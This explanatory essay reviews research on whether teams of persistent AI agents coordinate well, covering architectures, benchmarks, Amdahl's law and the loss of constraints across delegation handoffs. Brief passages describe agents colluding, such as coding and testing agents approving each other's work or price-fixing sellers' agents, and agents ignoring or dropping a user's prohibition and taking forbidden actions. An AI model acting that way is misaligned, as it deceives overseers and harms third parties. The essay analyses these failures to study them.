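# Should networks of persistent AI agents with memory and tool access be expected to coordinate well?

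## What would it mean for a network of AI agents to coordinate well?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer and stops. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the job ends or the budget runs out. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents similarly, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

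People now run persistent AI agents in groups, where the agents hand work to each other, edit the same code, share a budget, and encounter agents that belong to others. Whether to expect them to coordinate well depends first on what "well" means, and writers measure it in several ways.

### How one request becomes a network

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) formalizes the loop. At step $t$, agent $i$ has a history $h_{i,t}$, which contains its instructions and everything it has done and seen so far. The agent picks an action based on that history, $\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t})$; the environment returns an observation, $o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t})$; and the software appends both to make $h_{i,t+1}$. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only this history and its stored memory to go on. Each agent has its own history, and much of the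 trouble with teams starts because a fact in one agent's history reaches another agent only if somebody sends it in a message or leaves it where the other agent will look.

The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its instructions, tools and memory and delivers messages. Tools let an agent change things outside the conversation, and memory lets past events affect what it does next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual episodic agent, which discards everything at the end of a task, with a persistent agent, which carries notes, permissions, unfinished commitments or login credentials from one session to the next. An agent is persistent if old records can steer or authorise its new actions, even if it does not run continuously. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a live laboratory where twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting,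 sometimes with hostile intent, with agents that had lasting memory, email accounts, chat, file storage and a command line.

Suppose the secretary of a rowing club asks an agent for a website where members can reserve boats. The agent starts three others, one to build the database of boats and bookings, one to build the web page, and one to write the program that emails reminders. The first agent, which splits the work and later combines the results, is an orchestrator. The secretary is its principal, meaning the party on whose behalf it acts, and the orchestrator is in turn the principal of the three workers. If the reminder agent hands the wording of the emails to another agent, the secretary's request has passed through a delegation chain of three links. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation requires passing on authority and responsibility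 along with each piece of the task, and that somebody must remain accountable for the outcome.

Suppose the database agent stores every outing in universal time, and the reminder agent reads the stored times as local time. Each choice is sensible on its own, and a reviewer checking either agent's part alone would find no error, but the reminders give the wrong hour all summer. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), written from the perspective of Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, gives a similar case. An agent asked to clone the game *Flappy Bird* assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and the bird doesn't move like the one in the original. Even if both subagents receive the full request, they can still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees the other's work. Yan argues that every action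 involves small unstated decisions, which parallel agents make separately.

The same problem can arise over time when agents have persistent memory. For example, the secretary mentions in June that the eights are away for repair, and the orchestrator saves a note that members cannot book eights, without recording why. In September, a new worker reads the note and deletes the eights from the site.

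### Four arrangements

Designers can connect agents in several ways. One is to use independent agents, which each work alone, and somebody collects their outputs at the end. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the company searching software for security holes this way, with each agent assigned its own codebase, module or file.

In an orchestrator-worker network, one agent directs the others. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the search and creates parallel agents to carry it out. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the "agent teams" feature of Anthropic's coding tool, where a lead delegates research, debugging and building to teammates. Giving an agent a senior title does not by itself make it an orchestrator, though. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports on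 the journalist Evan Ratliff, who set up a company staffed by agents and told one of them, Kyle, that he was the chief executive. Kyle's authority existed only in his instructions. The software gave him no control over the other agents, and nothing in their set-up made them follow him.

In a peer-to-peer team, the agents can message one another and none of them leads. Anthropic also tried this on the security search. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a machine each and a shared forum, and had a separate agent decide which findings were real and new. Anthropic says current agents work well with another agent when they can treat it as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when it is a long-lived peer with its own goals.

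In the last arrangement, the agents serve different people. One of the settings in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is a fully booked clinic where 17 to 52 agents each act for one caller, so an urgent appointment for one patient displaces another patient's. If these agents can talk to each other, they are also a peer-to-peer team. It helps to separate how agents communicate from whom they serve, because colleagues can use a forum to share findings, while rivals can use the same forum to bargain, bluff or ignore each other. Real systems also mix communication structures. Kim and colleagues include a hybrid in their comparison, in which an orchestrator's workers can also talk to each other.

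### Four yardsticks

Agents coordinate when each one takes account of what the others are doing, so that their actions fit together. This definition doesn't specify how good the result has to be, so researchers set that standard by comparing the team with something else.

One way to judge a network's coordination is to compare it with a single agent that has the same computing budget. Kim and colleagues give the lone agent and the team equal tools, prompts and computation, because a team that wins by using several times as much computation mainly shows that more computation helps. A second comparison is with a single coordinator that holds everyone's requests and all the facts, which isolates how much is lost by dividing information among agents. A third is with the team's best member. If that agent would have done better alone than the group did, the group failed to use its expertise. The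 computer scientist James Zou told Science News that this happens because agents tend to seek a compromise even when they all know which one is the expert. The most demanding standard is the best achievable outcome, which researchers can calculate only when they designed the task and know its solution.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. The rowing club's website develops 20 faults, and four agents investigate. All four can read the code, but each can see the log of only one component. One agent runs on a stronger model than the others. After discussing the faults and voting, they trace 12 of them correctly.

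| Compared with | Faults traced | The team's 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent with the team's total budget | 10 | ahead by 2 |
| The best member, had the others deferred to it | 13 | behind by 1 |
| A single coordinator with all four logs | 17 | behind by 5 |
| The best achievable (one fault left no trace) | 19 | behind by 7 |

A vendor could truthfully report that teamwork raised performance by a fifth, and a critic that the team lost to one of its own members. The comparison in each row is also open to dispute, since the team might have lost to the lone agent too if the testers had given that agent the stronger model.

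A team of agents can do better than a single coordinator. In one of the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, where agents for several researchers share an overnight computing budget, a single coordinator running Claude Opus 5 reached 64% of the best achievable value. Some teams of four or eight users' agents beat their coordinator once they had a lead with the right instructions. So while a team that trails its coordinator has lost something by being a team, even one that matches it may be well short of the best achievable value.

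### Three ways to fail

In the time-zone mix-up, the agents fail even though they want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this miscoordination. The term applies only to agents with identical preferences over outcomes, who miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome. Two agents that each want the same prize do not qualify, since each prefers a different winner.

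Their own experiment shows how competent agents can fail to coordinate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Either convention works if all drivers follow it, but the two are incompatible. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31.

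Conflict is a failure among agents whose aims differ. Hammond and colleagues judge it against the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If the club has one boat free on Saturday and two members want it, one will be disappointed, but that is scarcity rather than conflict. Conflict can arise even when both members' agents obey their users, for example if both agents reserve every boat for the whole weekend to keep their options open and half the boats go unused. Some other allocation would then have served somebody better without leaving anyone worse off.

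In the remaining kind of failure, agents coordinate successfully when they should not. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically at the expense of a third party. The textbook case is sellers' agents that jointly keep prices high. Another would be a coding agent and a testing agent that approve each other's work to close the job.

Sorting failures this way matters because a remedy for one kind can worsen another. A better message channel is the obvious fix for the time-zone mix-up, but it would also help agents collude. The sorting does not cover everything, since agents can also fail through incompetence or because an attacker fooled them, whatever their aims. Hammond and colleagues treat these weaknesses separately, as risk factors.

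### Three expectations

People who have thought about networks of AI agents disagree about how well they will coordinate. Much of the disagreement is about how a team's measured shortfall against a single coordinator changes as the models improve and the team's arrangement stays the same.

Some expect agents to coordinate better as models improve. Yan wrote in June 2025 that collaborating agents were fragile, but that the missing skill, passing context from one agent to another, would "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines companies whose workers and managers are copies of a few excellent AIs. The copies share one vision, so no employee works against the firm, and they exchange internal representations instead of words, so there is "approximately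 no miscommunication, ever again." He puts his confidence at 25%, says he means future systems able to do nearly any human job, and concedes in a note that the gap between the AIs who know everything and the shareholders who know nothing would grow worse. Hammond and colleagues argue more cautiously that if agents have identical preferences and can communicate reliably, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. They therefore expect miscoordination to ease as models improve, but they don't extend this to conflict and collusion, which greater capability may make worse.

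Yan's follow-up, *Multi-Agents* (2026), reports that models had become much better at summarising their context for collaborators, and that Cognition now runs managers with teams of child agents. But managers still assumed that their children shared information they had never received, and each such problem "took dedicated work to fix". Yan says that the designs that work are mostly those in which one agent writes the code and the others advise or review, and he calls free-form swarms a distraction. He still expects the next models to start closing the communication gaps. Ten months of progress therefore bore out part of his forecast, but it took considerable work, and much of the success came from restricting what the agents may do.

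Others expect coordination to fail by default, because a network divides information and incentives among its members and intelligence alone does not overcome that division. Anthropic's 2026 study says, "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." Human groups rely on reputation, courts, norms and colleagues with long memories, all of which agents lack at the start. Paliskara and colleagues argue more narrowly that agents can each act reasonably for their own users and still produce a poor result together. These two sources are less independent than they look, since Paliskara's co-author Lampinen works at Anthropic and the other two did their research in an Anthropic fellowship. However, Hammond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict if the users'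 interests diverge. None of these sources claims that failure is permanent. Anthropic calls for new institutions and training environments, and predicts that specialised, coordinating agents will eventually beat brute-force search at jobs like finding security holes.

A third group thinks the question has no general answer. Kim and colleagues conclude from 260 controlled configurations that whether a team outperforms a lone agent depends on how well its arrangement fits the task, with teams far ahead on some work and far behind on other work. Tomašev and colleagues reach the same conclusion from contingency theory, a school of management research that denies that any one organisational structure is best everywhere. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, propose to use computer science, which has long studied when many machines outperform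 one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, likewise finds that useful growth depends on how the agents' interactions are organised as well as on their number.

Answering "it depends" is compatible with any result, so it is useful only when someone says in advance what the outcome depends on. Kim and colleagues did this with a model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of task configurations not used to fit it. The model was much worse at predicting how well an arrangement would perform, explaining a little over a third of the variation in cross-validation.

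## When does dividing work among agents help?

How much a team can gain from dividing work depends first on the task, because some tasks have long parts that can't be divided. Engineers encountered this limit when they began splitting programs across many processors, and they express it in a formula called Amdahl's law.

### The limit set by the task

Take a job that one agent finishes in one unit of time, and let $f$ be the fraction of it that several agents could do side by side. With $n$ agents, that fraction takes $f/n$. The remaining $1-f$ takes as long as before, since each step in it has to wait for the previous one. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

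$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

Suppose one agent needs ten hours to build a website, and nine of those hours are spent on parts that don't depend on each other. Ten agents would need one hour for the part that can't be divided and 0.9 hours for the rest, so they would finish in 1.9 hours, about 5.3 times as fast. If only five of the ten hours can be divided, ten agents would need 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Adding more agents would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would need at least five hours.

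The formula leaves out the time agents spend communicating. If every agent has to keep in touch with every other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ channels between them, which is 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty. With an orchestrator, each worker needs only one channel, so the number of channels grows in proportion to the number of workers. Suppose that each pair of agents on the more divisible website job has one thing to settle, and that everybody waits a minute while they settle it. Ten agents then lose 45 minutes, and their speed-up drops from 5.3 to 3.8. Twenty agents lose more than three hours, and their speed-up is only 2.2. The job finishes fastest with eight agents. A minute per pair is a pessimistic assumption, since real agents can hold several conversations at once, but any overhead that grows faster than the team will eventually make extra members slow the job down.

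Mieczkowski and colleagues tested these predictions on teams of one to five agents. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, and the figures here come from their March preprint. The agents wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed data, or drew a picture in code. Each job had twenty subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. The most divisible version had 18 independent subtasks, and the least divisible had 16 interdependent ones. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

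In the first experiment, the researchers decided which agent did what. Divisible jobs gained most from extra agents, mixed jobs gained less, and mostly serial jobs gained almost nothing, as the law predicts. But even on divisible jobs, the median speed-up was 2.19, significantly below the law's limit (about 3.6 for a team of five). GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of that shortfall.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and could message each other. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone, while the median for teams with assigned work was 1.36. Agents edited the same file at the same moment and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced files that a teammate had already finished, and started on functions before anyone had written the code those functions relied on. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared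 with 4 with assigned work. When assignments are fixed, the whole team waits for its slowest member. Agents that chose their own subtasks could shorten that wait by picking up unfinished work, but the median gap between the slowest agent and the average fell only from 2.64 seconds to 1.42, far too little to make up for the other problems.

In the teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralised, the researchers assigned the work, not an agent. They had written the dependencies themselves, so they could divide the work correctly without any planning by the agents. An orchestrator would have to discover the dependencies and could get them wrong, so part of the difference between 1.36 and 0.88 comes from giving the teams a perfect plan that no agent had to work out.

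Teams also cost more to run. Developers pay for a model's work by the token, a piece of text up to about a word long. On the mostly serial jobs, teams with assigned work used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a lone agent and were 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

### Teams and lone agents on the same budget

A team that is no faster might still be worth having if it gets more tasks right. Kim and colleagues measured success rates in their 260 configurations. These run up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, either as a lone agent or in one of four kinds of team (independent, orchestrated, peer-to-peer and hybrid). The table gives the lone agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

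| Benchmark | Lone agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% (peer-to-peer) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks with many tools) | 62.9% | +5.6% (peer-to-peer) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
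| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in *Minecraft*) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average effect across all the teams and benchmarks is −0.3%, so knowing only that a system has several agents gives no reason to expect it to perform better or worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues examined the agents' logs to explain the differences. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third considered the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A lone agent did the same research in sequence and didn't get as far. In *Minecraft*, a lone agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent look up the recipe and a second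 check an inventory everyone could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up budget that the team could have used for thinking.

Independent agents came last on five of the six benchmarks, partly because of how Kim and colleagues set them up. The software joined their outputs together without comparing the answers or taking a vote. This isolates the effect of working in parallel, but someone running four agents on the same problem would normally at least try to pick the best answer.

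The budgets were also less equal than "matched compute" suggests. Kim and colleagues matched the amount of reasoning, at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that lone agents and orchestrated teams succeeded about equally often, while lone agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams must therefore have used more tokens in total. This gave the teams an advantage, so the results where they did worse are more convincing than the results where they did better.

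Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns a team takes, so with a fixed budget each turn has to be shorter. They conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. This can't be a universal limit, because in their own test of team sizes, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

Teams seem to help less as the lone agent gets better, and this is the finding that matters most for the future. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to make things worse once the lone agent's success rate exceeds about 45%. Their explanation is that a strong agent leaves a team little to improve, while coordination takes as much effort as ever. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the finding as the title of their *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

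The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The 45% comes from a regression, which estimates how performance varies with several factors at once, and the 260 configurations share only six benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term that represents falling returns (the lone agent's success rate multiplied by the number of agents) was no longer significant. The lone agent's success rate by itself clearly remained significant, but that mainly shows that teams also do better on easier tasks. The 45% rule has better support from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly sorted 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

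Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and orchestrated teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. People often misread the first figure as meaning that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall averages show why it cannot be much higher. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and lone agents 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The log-based measure also had no significant effect on performance in the regression once the other factors were included.

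Other comparisons at equal budgets also favour the lone agent. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems, with five kinds of team. With the same amount of computation, the lone agent almost always did best or tied for best. The Stanford researchers attribute this to the information that can be lost at each handover. An agent that makes perfect use of the full record could work out anything a teammate could work out from a summary.

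Real models use long records imperfectly and often overlook what is in the middle. When the researchers heavily corrupted the input text, structured teams beat the single agent, because splitting up the material helped them find the relevant parts. Teams also gained more when they ran on weaker models, which is consistent with the falling returns Kim and colleagues describe. But these were text problems without tools, so they leave out much of what makes agents useful or causes them to interfere with each other.

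*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues (2026), which found that lone agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often match or beat teams at much lower cost. It also cites a warning from Ao and colleagues that applies to most of this literature: if a team makes more searches or reads more text than the lone agent, its advantage may come from the extra information, and no analysis of the scores can separate that from better coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore kept the model, tools and prompts the same while five arrangements of agents forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two arrangements. With only 100 questions, the experiment could have missed moderate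 differences and could not reliably detect small ones.

*The Cost of Coordination* describes a small experiment (N = 82) that tested whether teams fall behind only because they run out of time. ChatGPT-4o agents, working alone or in pairs, tried to solve puzzles in which the player works out a hidden story by questioning a host. The pairs explored more kinds of questions, and their questions were just as good, but they solved fewer puzzles. Doubling the time let everyone ask more questions but left the ratio between pairs and lone agents unchanged. Talking to each other instead of questioning the host accounted for 47% of the pairs' disadvantage. The rest was consistent with trouble combining the answers. The model is old by now, and better ones may waste less time on discussion.

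### Finding bugs and building a game

Teams tend to do well when their members' results can be added up. If two agents search different files for security holes, neither can spoil the other's work, and nobody has to choose between their answers. Anthropic's security search allows a comparison between agents working alone on assigned code and the swarm of 45 with a shared forum. The swarm's members could search anywhere in 15 open-source projects, and they reviewed each other's findings.

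Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 with 27 million. The swarm used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents, but about half of its findings lay outside the core directories, where the independent agents were told to look. In the core directories alone, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The swarm's whole advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where vulnerabilities were easier to find. Measuring what the forum added would require independent agents with the same budget and the same freedom.

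Anthropic does report that the swarm's members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, and that they were still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Amdahl's law doesn't describe this kind of work well, because the job has no fixed size and extra agents can find more vulnerabilities. Anthropic also calls the two methods complementary, since they had only 12 findings in common. But those 12 were more than half of the independent agents' findings, so combining the two methods would have added only nine findings to the swarm's total.

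These counts are Anthropic's own, and another agent decided which findings were valid. Developers' accounts of other successful agent teams need the same caution. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite the Virtual Lab, whose creators reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their team of agents had designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Such a report shows that a team can do the job, but not whether a lone agent with the same budget could have done it too. Developers also have little reason to publish failed attempts.

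Anthropic's second experiment used work whose parts have to fit together. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents, with a forum and a shared store of code, had twelve hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The games were all bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players couldn't make sense of the controls. Anthropic tried telling the agents to form their own teams, assigning teams, and appointing one agent as chief executive, but none of these changes made much difference.

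The models did differ in how they worked together. Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which take effect once somebody merges them into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with each other and the agents abandoned them. The share that the agents merged fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for these two models. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but did so by having agents avoid each other, with the typical agent writing nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also doing a relatively large share of its work in files that other agents had written to, and even that share was low.

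The models that merged more did not produce a good game, so more merging is not by itself evidence of progress towards teamwork. Keeping to one's own files is a sensible response to conflicts, and human programmers do it too, but it only works if somebody has designed the boundaries so that the pieces will fit. The smallest swarm had ten agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent would have built a better game.

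Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, argue that the usual benchmarks hardly test work that can be divided among agents. They examined 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks and judged that 98% of those from SWE-bench Verified and 74% of those from Terminal-Bench 2.0 consist of a single piece of work or steps that mostly follow one another. Kim and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified and a version of Terminal-Bench, so teams may have failed to win there partly because the tasks gave them little to divide.

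Chen and colleagues then built 48 business and software tasks in which substantial pieces of work depend on each other's results or change the same files. They ran a lone agent and four team systems, each on two models, and scored how much of each task was verifiably done. With GPT-6 Luna, the lone agent scored 17.7%, the best team 22.6%, and the other three teams between 5% and 10%. With DeepSeek-Flash, the lone agent scored 21.9% and the best team 23.9%. No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks. Interdependent work is evidently hard for a lone agent too, so a team's failure on it is not always a failure of teamwork, but most of these team designs made the work harder.

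### What a bigger budget buys

People who use agent teams are often willing to pay extra for a better result, and in that case a comparison at equal budgets is the wrong one. In October 2026 the Japanese trade publication @IT reported on tests by the AI company Cohere that show what the extra spending gains. The benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 programs that agents can run but cannot read. For each one, the agents must write a new program that behaves the same way, and the score is the average share of hidden tests passed. Cohere's teams have an orchestrator, which it calls the leader, and each worker sees only its own part of the task.

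With minimal instructions, a lone agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%, and a team of agents on the same model scored 61.8%. Cohere then told both to investigate and plan first, then write the code, then check it. This raised the lone agent's score to 57.7% and the team's to 63.1%. Better instructions alone therefore gained the lone agent more than half of the team's original 9.7-point lead, and the teams cost four to seven times as much as the lone agent.

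The lone agent already scored above 45%, the level at which Kim and colleagues expect extra agents to do harm, yet the team scored more than five points higher. This doesn't refute their rule, which is about teams with the same budget as a lone agent, but it is a reason not to conclude from the rule that strong models have no use for helpers. Separating the effect of teamwork from that of a larger budget would require testing a lone agent with four to seven times the budget, perhaps one that makes several attempts and keeps the best.

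Much of the cost was unnecessary. When workers helped only with investigation and planning, and the leader wrote and checked the code itself, the team scored 63.6%, about the same as a team that used workers at every stage (63.2%), and the cost of all 200 tasks fell from $510 to $249. Cohere attributes this to the benchmark, in which agents can learn what a hidden program does only by running it. Workers can each explore a different part and report back, and one agent that has seen all the reports then writes the code. On another benchmark, Commit0-Lite, the agents already have a skeleton of the code and the tests it must pass, so they have less to investigate. Handing out the coding worked best there in eight of ten team designs, though Cohere treats this as only suggestive because a lone agent already passed every test on 12 of the 16 tasks.

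A team with a Sol leader and investigators running the much less expensive GPT-5.6 Luna was better value still, scoring 60.5%. It achieved nearly half of the all-Sol team's gain over the lone agent for about 14% of the extra cost. Going from two Luna investigators to sixteen raised the score from 59.6% to 61.8%, at a total cost of $155. Each investigator ran the hidden program about seven times regardless of team size, so each added investigator gave the leader new observations. When the workers wrote or checked code instead, the score rose as the team grew from two workers to four, then fell slightly in larger teams, because additional coders only received smaller pieces of the same plan.

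## What gets lost when one agent delegates to another?

Cohere's leaders could write good programs from their investigators' reports because the reports contained what the leaders needed. Delegation always depends on a worker's brief to explain the request and on the worker's report to explain the result. Either can leave out needed information, even if every agent is honest and willing. Agents with their own aims add further problems.

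### One instruction, three handoffs

Suppose the rowing club's secretary tells the orchestrator to make the boat search faster, but not to change the public interface, which is the set of addresses and data formats that outside programs use to access the site. The regional league's calendar reads the club's bookings through this interface. The orchestrator gives the job to a database agent, which gives part of it to a coding agent, so the instruction goes through three handoffs.

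The orchestrator may drop the constraint because it is assigning database work and the constraint seems to be about the website. The database agent may reword it, so that "do not change the public interface" becomes "keep the site looking the same". The coding agent then leaves every button in place but renames a field that the calendar needs. Or the coding agent may receive the exact wording and disregard it, because it has a deadline and renaming the field is the quickest way to speed up the search. In each case the search gets faster, the club's own tests pass, and nobody notices a problem until the league's calendar comes up empty.

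A handoff is more likely to preserve the task than the rules for doing it, since an agent can't continue without knowing the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) suggests this explanation for why agents' summaries of their own long sessions mostly lose rules about how to do the work, a loss that benchmark scores often don't reveal. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports a similar pattern in handoffs between agents. On a scale where 1 means that every rule about using private information survived word for word, handoffs without a length limit scored about 0.80 and 25-word handoffs about 0.57, while nearly all the facts survived. But a lone agent with all the rules leaked private information more often than agents working from a handoff, so delegation isn't the only cause of leaks.

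A handoff can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is mandatory. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer agent correctly identify a missing approval, such as a security review required before a document could be sent out. A model then wrote a handoff to an executor agent, which chose what to do without seeing the original policy. When the handoff restated the requirement in full, no executor took the forbidden action. When it left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the requirement lost its force in 77% of cases and the executor took the forbidden action in 61%. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality.

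These percentages don't show how often ordinary agents make this mistake, because the researchers designed the handoffs to weaken the requirement and told the executor to trust the handoff and not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop. Their repairs are more informative. With 64 damaged handoffs, executors took the forbidden action 85% of the time. When the researchers added to the same handoffs that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime, the rate fell to zero. Instructing the executor to check for authorisation instead lowered the rate to 1.6%, but it didn't fix the handoff, so any other agent that read it would face the same problem.

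### The arithmetic of a long chain

If each handoff preserves a constraint with probability 0.95, and nothing restores it once it is lost, it survives three handoffs with probability $0.95^3$, or about 86%. Ten handoffs leave about 60%. Now add a check at every handoff that catches and repairs four errors in five. The chance of losing the constraint at each handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and ten handoffs leave about 90%:

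$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60, \qquad (1 - 0.05 \times 0.2)^{10} = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90.$$

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the handoffs are independent, meaning that the chance of a loss at one does not depend on what happened at the others. This assumption fails when agents run on the same model, because they tend to overlook the same things. Suppose half of all constraints always survive a handoff and the other half survive 90% of the time. On average, 95% of constraints still survive one handoff, but 67% survive ten, because all of the first half survive and only 35% of the second half do.

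Shared blind spots also make extra checks less useful. Two independent checks at each handoff would catch 96% of errors and raise survival over ten handoffs to 98%. If both checks miss the same fifth of errors, the second adds nothing and survival stays at 90%. Weakening an instruction can make it more likely to be lost later, since an agent told to "avoid changing the interface if possible" has less reason to pass that on than one that receives a prohibition.

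Evidence from debates between agents supports the emphasis on repair. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 91% of debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to correct an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Some of that difference is true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something. The debates also involved mostly small open-weight models, and no agent delegated to another.

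### Why a summary of a summary adds nothing

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why later agents can't repair a loss by writing better summaries. Let $X$ be the original request, $Y$ a brief based on it, and $Z$ a second brief that an agent writes from $Y$ alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one can learn about the request by reading the brief. Suppose the secretary could have sent her request either with the constraint or without it, and the orchestrator would have written the same brief in both cases. Nothing further down the chain can then depend on which request she sent. The coding agent may guess from general knowledge that outside programs use the interface, but it would make the same guess in either case.

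Under the inequality, a chain can still preserve all the information if each agent copies its brief perfectly, and a later agent can make a brief clearer. The inequality stops applying once the writer of $Z$ can read the secretary's own message, because $Z$ then depends on $X$ directly as well as through $Y$. The coding agent could then compare its brief with her words and notice the missing constraint. If every agent read the whole history, much of the benefit of dividing the work would be lost, but attaching a short request unchanged to every brief adds very little reading.

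*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) works out when missing information makes errors unavoidable. An agent can always act correctly if at least one action is acceptable in every situation consistent with what it sees. For example, a coding agent that doesn't know whether the secretary prohibited changes to the interface can safely leave it alone, as long as it can speed up the search some other way. But if $k$ situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee being right more than $1/k$ of the time.

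Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which teams committed, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared setting. Hiding the last event made three different histories look identical. With longer reasoning, reviewers or majority votes, the model got between 12 and 17 tasks right, which is consistent with guessing one time in three. With one sentence describing the hidden event, it got all 40. Without that event, the tasks could be solved only by luck, so the results mostly confirm the mathematics. In a delegation chain, though, some agent usually has the missing fact, and Heng classes such failures as communication problems that a team could avoid.

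### What happens as chains get longer

Several experiments pass text along chains of different lengths. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, found more distortion in longer chains. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that tentative claims had lost their qualifications by the end of a 100-step chain. Asking a model to then prepare the result for a human reader restored almost nothing, as the average number of surviving pieces of information went from 8.7 to 8.8.

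The loss depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports no such degradation when a strong model was told to pass the content on faithfully, but clear degradation with a weak one. An error planted in the weak model's chains was still there at the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the message format. Using small models as intermediaries to save money can therefore cost more than it saves.

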